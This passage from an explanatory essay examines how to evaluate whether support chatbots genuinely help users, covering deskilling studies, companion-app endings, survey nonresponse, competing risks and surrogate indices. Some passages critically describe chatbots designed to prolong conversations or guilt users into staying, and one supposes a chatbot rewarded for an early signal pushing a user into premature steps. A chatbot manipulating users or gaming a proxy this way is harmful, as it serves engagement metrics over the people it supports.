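| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or more able programmers may have chosen the better approaches. Still, the approaches in the top and fourth rows begin with the same request, and a company that counted accepted code would record both as successes.

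Other experiments have found that AI helps. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with AI scored higher on a test taken without it. The gain was about a quarter of what students without AI learned from a study session, and a smaller gain remained a week later. However, students with access to AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test. Fan notes that the gains went mainly to people who had asked the AI to explain concepts, and that people who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

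Fan also describes a trial with 968 participants that is closer to Ruth's case. People practiced responding with empathy while an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the skills measured, a very large effect. The AI didn't write their responses for them, so the practice was more like rehearsing a hard conversation than asking for a script.

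Unassisted tests are hard to run outside a laboratory. In early trials of the programming study, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and record screens to stop them. A company that emailed its users a quiz and asked them not to use a chatbot would have no such control.

Some products already measure how well users perform without help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a programming contest website that gives members a skill rating. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary members, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests, who may use AI to add to their practice rather than replace it. However, Codeforces doesn't enforce any ban on AI, so the ratings may partly reflect AI help.

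### Doctors who go back to working without AI

The people in those studies were learning something new. Skilled people might also lose an ability they already have, which researchers call deskilling. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after. If the decline is real, about six more patients in every hundred went home with a growth that the same doctors would previously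 have found.

The decline may not be entirely real. The study wasn't randomized, and the patients seen in the later months may have had fewer growths. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was taken away.

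The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, then fell to 36.3% after it was taken away. After adjusting for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first. So the AI raised their performance while they had it but had no detectable effect on their own skill. Some of these doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, so a modest change would be easy to miss.

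Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the AI may look less carefully when it is off, but recover once it is gone for good. If so, a test on the first day without AI would exaggerate the lasting loss. Similarly, a user who feels helpless on the day they cancel a chatbot might be fine a month later.

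### Help that fades

If help can get in the way of learning, a chatbot could give less of it as the person improves. Fan describes a range of assistance, from giving the answer, through hints and feedback, to evaluating the person's own attempt, and the chatbot would move the user along it over time. Fan explains why this might work with a finding from the psychology of learning called desirable difficulties: practice that feels harder, because people have to remember things and correct their own errors, often produces learning that lasts longer.

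Suppose a task has ten steps and a person can do two of them. They can learn one new step per session by attempting it with a hint, and they learn nothing from steps that the chatbot does for them. One chatbot always does everything. Another does only the steps that the person can't yet attempt:

| After session | Constant help: steps done by the chatbot | Constant help: steps the person can do alone | Fading help: steps done by the chatbot | Fading help: steps the person can do alone |
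|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Both people finish the whole task every time, so the quality of their work is the same throughout. If the chatbot is taken away after session eight, the person with constant help drops from completing ten steps to two, while the person with fading help does as well as before. The person with fading help therefore has no reason to come back for session nine.

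Fading help should therefore be distinguishable from ordinary churn, because the gap between what the person can do with the chatbot and without it should close before they leave. Owen, who quit because the breathing exercises didn't work, would show no such change.

The experiments above don't test this prediction directly, because the Turkish tutor and the empathy trainer gave the same kind of help throughout. Fading help too fast is also a risk. In a semester-long trial with 329 students that Fan describes, beginners who got only questions to reflect on often failed to act on them. Feedback that told students what to fix about tripled their odds of revising their work, and a mixture of the two did best.

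Users may not want fading either. Four of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study did the opposite, starting with questions and ending by delegating all the work. They had been told to finish as quickly as possible, which is how many people use a chatbot at work. If one assistant starts withholding answers, users can easily switch to another.

### Forced breaks and chosen exits

In a deactivation experiment, the researchers decide when people lose access, whereas Ruth stopped using the chatbot when she chose to, after she had talked to her manager. She would have lost the rehearsals if it had been taken away in January, but losing it in March would have made no difference.

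An average over many users can hide this completely. Suppose 100 people use a support chatbot. Forty are in the middle of a problem, and losing the chatbot makes each worse off by three points on some scale. The other 60 have solved their problem but still check in every night out of habit, and losing the chatbot makes each better off by two points. The total is −120 + 120 = 0, so the experiment finds no average effect. Researchers would learn more by recording at the start what each person wants from the chatbot and whether they have got it, then analyzing the two groups separately.

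These experiments also recruit from current users, so they exclude people like Owen, who have already given up. Volunteers must then accept the payment offered. Someone whose job depends on ChatGPT, or who is deeply attached to it, might turn down $40 a week, which leaves out some of the people a company should worry about most. Those who agree know they will get the product back on a fixed date, which makes going without it for two weeks easier than leaving for good.

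Two weeks is also a short time for someone to lose a friend or a skill. In the ChatGPT experiment, differences in how competent and autonomous people felt appeared only at the follow-up, a month after the start. Shen and Tamkin's programmers took their quiz within the hour. One trial that Fan describes gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied the traditional way. Nobody has yet run an experiment that removes AI for a year, and willing participants would be hard to find.

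The unassisted test also requires that the person wants to be able to do the task alone. Few people with a maps app would consider it a failure that they can't cross a strange city without it, and almost none of the college students wished that maps apps didn't exist. Someone who asks a chatbot to fill in a tax form once a year may feel the same way. They would score terribly without help and might reasonably not care, so whoever runs the test has to ask people first which abilities they want to keep.

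## When leaving is harmful and staying is reasonable

Some people who stop using a support chatbot lose the only help they can get. Others have good reasons to use one for years. A company that counted every exit as a success would misjudge both groups, and could harm them if it redesigned its product to make more people leave.

### People with no other help

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 American adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. The researchers interviewed all of them, and some also kept a diary for four weeks, joined a focus group or gave a final interview. Most had first used a chatbot for work, study or planning, then drifted into talking about personal matters.

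For most participants, the chatbot filled gaps in the support they had, such as the hours when a therapist wasn't available. Several couldn't afford therapy, or had lost their therapist when they moved or changed jobs. One couldn't pay $200, or even the lower rate that BetterHelp, an online therapy company, offered instead. Others had friends but didn't want to wear them out with complaints.

These users valued chatbots for their immediate answers, low cost, help in putting feelings into words, and lack of judgment. Some also described dependence. One man had stopped therapy partly because of the cost, and felt much less lonely once he could talk to a chatbot. He created a romantic partner on it and often talked to it for hours. When he cut back, he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" and called his use an addiction. A woman who mainly talked through her feelings with a chatbot wished she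 had a person to talk to instead. She also thought it encouraged her to dissect every conversation when she could have moved on sooner.

Another woman said the chatbot's constant questions made her spiral, until talking to a human therapist resolved the problem. Participants without a therapist didn't have that option. Many knew the risks and kept using chatbots because the alternatives were worse or didn't exist, so Vecchione and colleagues warn against interpreting continued use as trust or acceptance.

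The sample was small and self-selected, and there was no comparison group to show whether these people would have done better without a chatbot. The researchers also screened out anyone in acute distress, who might have the most to lose. The experiment in which people gave up ChatGPT for two weeks is weak evidence about someone with no one else to talk to, because its volunteers used ChatGPT mostly for work.

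Whether leaving is good for a person therefore depends partly on what they leave for. If Owen had quit the chatbot and gone to a doctor, leaving might have been good for him even though the chatbot had failed him. A company could find out by asking people who leave what they are doing about the problem now.

### Endings people choose

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study from the MIT Media Lab, examines how relationships with AI companions end. The researchers collected posts from five Reddit communities, including those for Character.AI and Replika. They used a language model to pick out posts that might concern an ending or a disruptive change, then analyzed about 800 of them by hand.

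The paper's count of more than 80,000 posts about endings is probably far too high. In a random sample of 500 posts, the researchers found only 50 about endings. At that rate, the 307,717 readable posts would include about 31,000. The error matters little for the findings, which come from the posts the researchers read.

People who had decided to leave were more likely to move on and to write about the relationship as finished. One user said that a companion had helped them realize they were transgender and given them the confidence to come out. They then left because they didn't want to keep "hiding in a digital space", and they saw leaving as a step forward.

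When a company changed or removed the AI companion, people more often got stuck trying to bring it back. Some moved their chat histories to another service and tried to recreate the companion there. One knew the copy would fail again but described being unable to stop.

These accounts don't prove that having a choice helps people recover. Those who manage to leave may have been less attached or had more support to begin with. The study gives no counts for the two groups, doesn't follow anyone over time, and misses people who left the forum along with the app. Choosing to leave can also hurt. A married man uninstalled his companion app because it was taking up more and more of his time and thoughts, and afterward he felt "empty". A survey that week might have recorded a bad outcome, even though he had good reasons to leave.

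Poonsiriwong and colleagues turned their findings into four design principles, with mock-ups of an app whose companion is a small cloud:

| Principle | What the mock-ups show |
|---|---|
| Closure, not ambiguous loss | The app suggests an ending after the user has reached out to a friend, or the companion proposes one |
| Restoration, not rumination | The user reviews the social skills they have practiced and gets an invitation to start something new |
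| Practice, not artificial intimacy | Role-play has a clear label, an exit button and a discussion afterward |
| Relatedness, not dependency | The app prompts the user to contact a friend and provides space to write the message |

The mock-ups are meant to stimulate discussion. The researchers haven't tested them on users, so there is no evidence yet that they help anyone. One also fits poorly with the finding that inspired it, because if the companion proposes the ending, the user no longer starts it. If the user can't decline, the ending is still imposed, though more politely.

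*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI companions have no natural endpoint, and that some users feel guilty about abandoning theirs. It gives the example of the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s that died if its owner neglected it, which upset many children. Some Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a partner and moved away. Knox and colleagues suggest that a happy story for the companion might make leaving easier, though this too is untested.

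### Endings companies impose

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its companion app. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that users afterward described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". Anyone who kept opening the app hoping to find the old companion would still have counted as retained.

Woebot Health shut down its therapy chatbot on June 30, 2025, after giving users about two months to download their conversations, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Aguilar confirmed the closure that week in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025). Everyone still using the app had to leave, whether they had recovered or were in crisis.

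OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), the company retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and if the percentage is a share of all users, the total includes many who didn't pay and so couldn't choose the model. People who lost GPT-4o and switched to its successor stayed on ChatGPT, so a retention chart wouldn't show their loss.

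Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports. The company warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if it couldn't find a buyer to keep it running. It has since found one, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and a court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. The service continues for now, but the sale excludes accounts belonging to users under 18, so those users will presumably lose them.

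None of these departures means that the user or the product succeeded. A company should record them separately from exits people chose. Otherwise, after a shutdown, an analyst might mistakenly count a large group of users who never return as lasting successes. The premature discharges that worried England's drug-treatment officials would inflate an exit count in the same way.

### Good reasons to stay

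Some needs don't end. A person whose depression returns every few winters might use a chatbot to spot the early signs, stop in the spring and come back in November. Their return would be part of managing a long-term illness, and counting it as a failed graduation would penalize the product for being available when they needed it.

A disabled person may need a chatbot indefinitely, like a wheelchair, rather than for a limited time, like a course of therapy. Knox and colleagues note that even simple voice assistants can help autistic teenagers and people with limited mobility or multiple sclerosis. If someone with multiple sclerosis used a voice assistant less from one month to the next, the most likely explanations might be that it had stopped understanding their speech or that they had become too ill to use it.

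Other needs recur because of how people live. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants, who had moved to the United States, used ChatGPT for advice that suited American culture. The participant might stop needing this advice after a few years, or might keep meeting new situations that call for it. Someone who regularly writes stories with a chatbot for fun has no problem to solve, so the idea of graduating doesn't apply.

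### Asking whether people endorse their reliance

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives a test for distinguishing these cases from harmful dependence. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone with multiple sclerosis would probably endorse relying on a voice assistant. The man who called his use an addiction probably wouldn't endorse it, at least for the hours he regretted.

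Knox and colleagues similarly distinguish first-order agency, which concerns what a person wants now, from second-order agency, which concerns what they want to want. Giving a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit serves only the first. If Ruth had decided not to go over the dispute after midnight, a chatbot that reopened it at one in the morning would also serve only her first-order agency.

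The test is incomplete because people's answers depend on what they compare their reliance with. The woman who wished she had a person to talk to might sincerely endorse using a chatbot rather than talking to nobody, and just as sincerely reject it if the alternative were a good friend. A company that recorded only her first answer would conclude that her reliance was fine. If it recorded only the second, it might take away her main support.

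People can also endorse their use of a product because of a mistaken belief. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried that his companion would suffer alone if he stopped talking to her. He had plainly thought about it and planned to continue, but part of his reason was this worry, which was almost certainly unfounded. Similarly, people may endorse relying on an agreeable chatbot because they wrongly think it is objective.

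How a company asks the question will affect the answer. "Do you worry that you depend on the chatbot too much?" suggests that the person should worry, and "How has the chatbot supported you?" assumes that it has. A more balanced version might go like this:

1. Over the next month, would you like to use the chatbot more, less, about the same amount, or not at all? (You can also answer "I don't know".)
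2. What is the main reason for your answer?
3. If the chatbot weren't available, what would you do instead?

The second question might reveal a belief like the Replika user's, and the third would show whether the person has other help. As with symptom questionnaires, the questions shouldn't come from the chatbot or from a pop-up in the middle of an upsetting conversation. A short survey sent the next day would be better, repeated some weeks later to see whether the answers have changed.

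The company can also test the survey itself. Suppose it sends the survey to 2,000 people, listing "less" as the first option for half of them and the last option for the other half. If 34% of the first group and 26% of the second choose "less", the order is affecting the answers, because chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The survey might also make people think they should cut back. To check, the company could leave out some randomly chosen users and compare their later chatbot use with that of the users who were sent the survey.

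People's behavior is another check. Someone who says they want to use the chatbot less, but whose use rises for two months, may need help cutting down. A long session is less reason for concern if the person says they are content.

### The charge of paternalism

Adults who enjoy a chatbot haven't asked its maker to wean them off it, so critics can fairly call a company paternalistic if it decides they would be better off elsewhere and designs the product accordingly. The company can't see the rest of its users' lives and may assume they have friends or therapists when they don't. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that their own designs face this problem, because some users have nowhere to move on to, and for people who face stigma, an AI companion may be the only place where they can be open.

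The objection is sound against a product that tries to make everyone leave. It has much less force against one that helps people do what they have chosen. Suppose 100 people use a support chatbot, and 30 of them want to stop within three months while 70 want to continue. One version of the chatbot asks people what they want and helps with that. Another urges everybody to move on:

| | Helps with the chosen goal | Urges everyone to leave |
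|---|---|---|
| Wanted to stop, and stopped (of 30) | 18 | 24 |
| Wanted to continue, and continued (of 70) | 65 | 30 |
| Total who left | 23 | 64 |
| Total who did what they had chosen | 83 | 54 |

The second version would score much higher on a count of exits, although it drove away 40 people who wanted to stay. But it helped six more of the people who wanted to stop than the first version did. Adding firmer reminders to the first version, for anyone who asks for them, might help those six without bothering the other 70.

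Keeping the product as it is wouldn't be neutral either. Companion apps that make people feel guilty for saying goodbye already steer users toward staying, as do chatbots that end every reply with a question.

Vecchione and colleagues would go further than voluntary goals. They recommend letting users set stopping points, but also building in limits on repeatedly going over the same distress, and changing the pace when a conversation becomes long or repetitive. They argue that people shouldn't have to police a chatbot while they are upset, when keeping to a limit is hardest. One way to reconcile this with respect for users' choices is to separate how the chatbot behaves from whether people can use it. A company can stop its chatbot from prolonging conversations without anyone's permission, but it should have a much stronger reason, such as immediate danger or the user's age, before it cuts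 off someone who wants to continue.

For cases in between, users should be able to set a goal of using the chatbot less, because they know things about their lives that the company doesn't, and to revise that goal when their lives change. If Ruth had planned to stop by March and her manager broke their agreement in April, holding her to the plan would leave her without help when the problem returned. A request to loosen a limit could take effect the next day, as changes did in the phone experiment described earlier, so that she couldn't loosen it on the spot at one in the morning. The company should also keep the original goal on record, because a chatbot could otherwise improve its results by talking people into easier goals.

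Users should also be able to refuse to set a goal without losing features or having to justify themselves. People who must choose a goal to get past a screen will choose anything, so the company will learn nothing from their answers. Someone who writes stories on Sunday afternoons could select "no goal" once and not see the question again unless they looked for it.

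## Building the measure, with a worked example

To find out whether a support chatbot helps people, its makers have to track everyone who starts using it, ask a sample of them later how they are doing, and compare the answers with those of similar people who went without it. The example below does this for the kind of chatbot Ruth and Owen used. All the figures for that chatbot are invented.

### Counting the graduates

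In January, 1,000 people start using the chatbot. Each fills in a short questionnaire about the problem that brought them. By day 90, 700 have stopped, meaning they haven't opened the app for 30 days. The company set that rule in advance, so nobody can move an exit date to improve the results.

An outside survey team picks 200 of the 700 leavers at random and contacts them. Of these, 120 answer:

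| Situation at day 90 | Answers | Share of answers | Estimate for all 700 leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably improved | 60 | 50% | 350 |
| Not improved, now seeing a human helper | 12 | 10% | 70 |
| Not improved, using another chatbot | 18 | 15% | 105 |
| Not improved, without help | 24 | 20% | 140 |
| Worse | 6 | 5% | 35 |

Therapy researchers count a person as reliably improved if their score improved by more than the questionnaire's measurement error, and the same test works here. Suppose all 60 also say they stopped because they no longer needed the chatbot. The team has to ask why people stopped, because someone can get better and then leave over the price. Based on these answers, about 350 of the 700 leavers graduated.

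Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. With 120 answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 290 to 410 graduates. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it wouldn't reveal anything about people who don't answer.

### The 80 who didn't answer

The estimate of 350 assumes that the 80 people who didn't reply improved as often as the 120 who did. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that, except in special cases, a single estimate from an incomplete survey depends on an assumption nobody can test. But the survey team can always work out the lowest and highest possible results. If none of the 80 improved, 60 of the 200 did (30%), or 210 graduates among the 700. If all of them improved, 140 did (70%), or 490 graduates.

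The gap between these bounds depends only on the share of people who don't answer. Here the gap is 40% of 700, or 280 people. Contacting all 700 leavers wouldn't shrink it if 40% of them still didn't answer.

That much nonresponse is realistic. *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy* covers 6,701 people who started treatment at an Australian online clinic. Despite weekly prompts by email and telephone, 36% gave no answers at the end of treatment.

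The true figure is probably in the lower half of the range, because therapy patients who skip a final questionnaire tend to have improved less. *Improving access to psychological therapy* found good evidence of this at two English services, where scores from every session showed how those patients had been doing.

Weighting can correct for differences that the company is able to see. Suppose the app asks people every two weeks how they are doing, and half of the 200 said they felt better at their last check-in:

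| Last check-in before leaving | Contacted | Answered | Improved, of those who answered | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt better | 100 | 80 | 50 (62.5%) | 1.25 |
| Did not feel better | 100 | 40 | 10 (25%) | 2.5 |

People who had felt better were twice as likely to answer, so the plain average counts them too heavily. The weights correct this by making each group's answers represent everyone contacted in that group. The weighted number of improved people is (50 × 1.25) + (10 × 2.5) = 87.5 out of 200, which scales to about 306 improved graduates instead of 350.

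Weighting still assumes that, within each group, the people who didn't answer the survey did as well as those who did. Christensen and Mackinnon describe the same condition for the statistical models that trials use to handle dropouts, which require the data already collected to include whatever caused people to drop out. If Owen ignored the survey because he'd had another bad night, his last check-in in February may not reflect that.

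A more reliable remedy is to try much harder to reach a few people. Say the survey team picks 40 of the 80 at random, phones them at different times of day and offers to pay them. It reaches 32, of whom 12 have improved. The estimate for all leavers is now 294 graduates if none of the remaining eight improved, and 350 if all eight did. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates has fallen from 280 people to 56, before adding the margin of error from sampling.

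The rest of the example keeps the simple figure of 50%, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

### Durable graduations

Some graduates will be back with the same problem. Let *N* be the number of people who start, *L* the share who leave by day 90, *G* the share of leavers who have graduated, and *R* the share of graduates who return with the same problem within six months. The number of durable graduations, *D*, is then

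*D* = *N* × *L* × *G* × (1 − *R*)

If 20% of graduates return with the same problem, *D* is 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 280. The bounds of 210 and 490 graduates put *D* between 168 and 392.

To find *R*, the survey team has to ask people who return why they came back. If Ruth returns in August to prepare for a job interview, she is still a durable graduate. The team should also contact a sample of graduates who haven't returned, since some will have relapsed. The final figure for the January starters isn't available until about nine months after they began.

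### Several ways to leave

Each kind of exit rules out the others. Owen can't graduate from a chatbot he has already given up on. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) calls this a competing risk, meaning an event that prevents the event of interest from happening. For example, a heart patient who dies of cancer can't die of heart disease.

Competing risks cause problems for the Kaplan-Meier method, a common way to estimate how many people will experience an event by a certain date. The method works for people whose outcome isn't known yet, such as someone who joined three weeks ago and is still using the chatbot. It assumes that people who drop out of the data are as likely to experience the event afterward as people who remain. An analyst interested in graduation might treat Owen the same way, as if his data had merely stopped in February.

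Suppose the 700 exits were spread over three months:

| Month | Using it at the start | Graduated | Left for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 200 |
| 2 | 700 | 140 (20%) | 120 |
| 3 | 440 | 110 (25%) | 30 |

If the analyst treats the other exits as missing data, the share who haven't graduated by the end is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54, so 46% appear to have graduated, but only 350 of the 1,000 users (35%) did. The 46% estimates how many would have graduated if nobody left for any other reason and users like Owen went on to graduate at the same rate as those who stayed. Treating graduations as missing data in the same way gives 38% for the other exits. The two figures add up to 84%, but only 70% of users left.

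The right calculation multiplies each month's graduation rate by the share of starters still there at the start of that month, then adds the results: (1 × 0.10) + (0.70 × 0.20) + (0.44 × 0.25) = 0.35. Austin and colleagues call this total the cumulative incidence. When everyone has had their full 90 days, it equals the number of graduates divided by the number of starters. When some people joined more recently, the Aalen-Johansen estimator described in *An introduction to competing risks in epidemiology* extends the same sum to include them.

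The error can be sizable in real data. Among patients hospitalized with heart failure, Austin and colleagues estimated the five-year risk of dying from cardiovascular disease at 36.8%, while the Kaplan-Meier method gave 43.0%.

They also found that patients with cancer were less likely to die of heart disease. This was because some died of cancer first. Among patients still alive, the rate of death from heart disease was about the same with or without cancer. A chatbot that drives people away in the first week would reduce graduations in the same way, and a team that looked only at the graduation rate among current users would see nothing wrong.

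In marketing, *Modeling Customer Lifetimes with Multiple Causes of Churn* (Braun and Schweidel, 2011) separates the reasons for leaving that a telecommunications company can influence, such as poor service, from those it can't, such as a customer moving away. In a survey it cites of 765 business owners who had cancelled a bank's payment service, 57% had done so for reasons beyond the bank's control. A support chatbot would need another category for people who leave because they no longer need it.

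Braun and Schweidel also show that fixing one cause of churn helps less than a company might expect, because some of the customers it saves soon leave for another reason. Likewise, better exercises might have kept Owen for another month, but not long enough for him to get well.

### What would have happened anyway

People who keep using the chatbot can also improve. If 90 of the 300 who stayed have reliably improved by day 90, the total is 440 of the 1,000 people who started, or 44%.

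Many of these people would have improved without the chatbot. To estimate how many, the company could randomly assign new applicants to start immediately or wait 90 days. Everyone would get information about other sources of help, and nobody in danger would have to wait. If 36% of the waiting group improve, the chatbot accounts for the remaining 8 percentage points, or 80 people per 1,000. Unlike a deactivation experiment, which recruits current users, this design includes people who would have quit in the first week.

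The 80 is a net figure, so the chatbot might have helped 100 people who would otherwise have stayed the same and held back 20 who would otherwise have recovered. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the 280 durable graduations the chatbot caused, because people who never used it can't graduate from it. If a company advertised that it had helped all 280, it would be taking credit for some who would have recovered anyway.

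An 8-point effect is easy to miss. With 200 answers from each group, the margin of error would be nearly 10 points in either direction, so the result would be compatible with no benefit. The company would need about 600 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would also need similar response rates from both groups. People on a waiting list still want something from the company, which gives them a reason to answer that Owen doesn't have.

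Waiting could also lead some people to put off seeing a doctor because they expect to get the chatbot in April, which would make the chatbot look better than it is.

### Testing a colder version

Now suppose a product team decides that more people should leave. It builds a colder version that gives short answers and ends conversations early. Another team builds a clingier version that always has one more question. Each goes to 1,000 randomly chosen new users:

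| Version | Left by day 90 | Leavers who improved | Stayers who improved | Improved, of all who started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 350 | 90 | 44% |
| Colder | 850 | 255 | 40 | 29.5% |
| Clingier | 500 | 200 | 130 | 33% |
| No chatbot (waiting group) | – | – | – | 36% |

A company would choose the colder version if it counted exits as successes and the clingier one if it maximized retention. Either way, fewer people improve than with no chatbot.

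If the company had judged by retention, it would have correctly rejected the colder version, since only 150 people kept using it, but wrongly accepted the clingier one. If it had treated more exits as better, it would have correctly rejected the clingier version but wrongly accepted the colder one. The company can't know which situation it is in without asking people how they are.

### Predicting the outcome early

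Product teams rarely wait 90 days for a result. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments at these companies typically last between three days and three months, and platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, offer a way to use early signals without guessing how much each one matters. It combines two sets of data. For past users, the company knows the early signals and how things eventually turned out. For people in a new experiment, it knows which version they got and their early signals, but not yet the outcome. The surrogate index is the outcome to expect for someone with given early signals and starting characteristics:

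*μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

Here *Y* is the later outcome, *S* is the set of early signals, *X* is what the company knew about the person at the start, and E means the average. Analysts estimate the index from past users, calculate it for everyone in the new experiment, and compare its average between the two versions.

In the simplest case, the index is a weighted sum. Suppose that past users who took a step toward their goal by week two were 30 percentage points more likely to improve by day 90, and that each extra point of sleep quality at week two added 5 percentage points. If a new version gets 10 more people in every 100 to take a step and raises average sleep quality by 0.2 points, the predicted gain is (0.10 × 30) + (0.2 × 5) = 4 percentage points.

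This is correct only if three things are true. The people who got each version must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The version must affect the later outcome only through the early signals. And the signals must predict the outcome in the new experiment as they did among past users. If the new version helped people sleep at first but led them to see their friends less by week six, the signals from week two would not show the damage.

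Athey and colleagues tested the method on a trial of job training for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where they already knew the results over nine years. They set those results aside and tried to predict them from the first few quarters, using data from three other places to estimate the index. The training had actually raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points:

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index's prediction of the nine-year effect |
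|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, assuming that the early effect would last would have produced an estimate nearly twice the true effect. The index came close because data from the other places had shown how well early employment predicts later employment, but it needed all six quarters of data. With three quarters or fewer, the training was still markedly associated with later employment after the researchers accounted for the early signals, so those signals had not captured its whole effect. A company can't run that check until it has the later outcomes for at least one experiment.

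*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success in business. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on revenue over 18 months. Using short-term revenue alone to choose whom to target did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

### How optimizing a signal can spoil it

Athey and colleagues use advertising as an example. When ads are informative, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks predict sales. If the advertiser then switches to clickbait, clicks rise but sales don't. Adding another signal, such as time spent on the seller's website, reduces the problem because clickbait is less likely to raise both.

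A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a version of this inside a company. Suppose use on day 7 has always predicted use on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. Use on day 7 would rise, but for a reason unrelated to why it used to predict use on day 60.

The support chatbot's signals have the same weakness. Taking a step by week two predicts improvement because people usually take one when they are ready. A chatbot rewarded for that signal could push Ruth into confronting her manager in the first week, before she had rehearsed, or persuade her to count writing a to-do list as a step.

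According to Sigerson and colleagues, people at these platforms generally agreed that a surrogate index goes out of date and works well only for experiments like those it was built from. An index built from tests of reminders may therefore mislead a team that is changing the chatbot's personality. The people at these platforms also agreed that validating an index requires running at least some long experiments.

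Most participants thought that effects rarely change direction over time. At Netflix, a review of 200 tests found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months in 95% of cases. This is reassuring about retention but is little evidence about well-being, because the long-term outcomes were mostly business measures, such as daily users after six months.

The exceptions are also relevant to chatbots, since several involve quality. When Facebook started sending only relevant notifications, people spent less time there at first but more after a year. When it removed some quality controls from its feed for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month and lower after two years. A less flattering chatbot might likewise look worse in a short test than in a year-long one.

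A company could check its index by keeping a small random group on the old version for nine months and comparing the predicted effect with the real one. It should measure the early signals and the later outcomes on different people. Otherwise, if one group by chance has more people who recover quickly, both the signals and the outcomes will look better in that group, and the index will seem to predict the outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues note that this error appears even in fake experiments, where analysts shuffle the group labels so there is no real effect.

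### Asking people weeks later

All of this depends on people answering questions after they have left. Anderson and colleagues propose opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. Researchers could use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and questions about the particular decision or habit the person wanted help with. The answers would first be used to evaluate the chatbot. Companies would use them in training only after researchers had shown that they measured the right thing.

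Critics can object that the answers would be sparse, biased and different for every kind of problem. They can also object that a company with a target for life outcomes has a reason to pry. It might start reading messages for signs of a divorce, or ask for access to people's sleep trackers.

Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and must protect privacy. They reply that companies already optimize chatbots for engagement and retention, which can also affect people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects. They ask for a minimal set of outcome questions that users can decline, and for companies to disclose what each mode of a chatbot is optimized for.

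Their reply is more convincing for evaluation than for training. A survey team can estimate how many leavers improved from a few hundred answers, without linking them to anyone's conversations, and noise in individual answers largely averages out. A company training a model has to link each answer to what the chatbot said, which means keeping intimate conversations for months alongside a record of how the person's life turned out.

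Requiring users to opt in to follow-up makes missing answers a bigger problem. If only 40% of starters agree, the bounds on improvement are at least 60 percentage points apart. Asking for permission at the start would help, because neither Ruth nor Owen knows yet how things will go. If the request came as they were leaving, Ruth would probably be more willing to agree than Owen.

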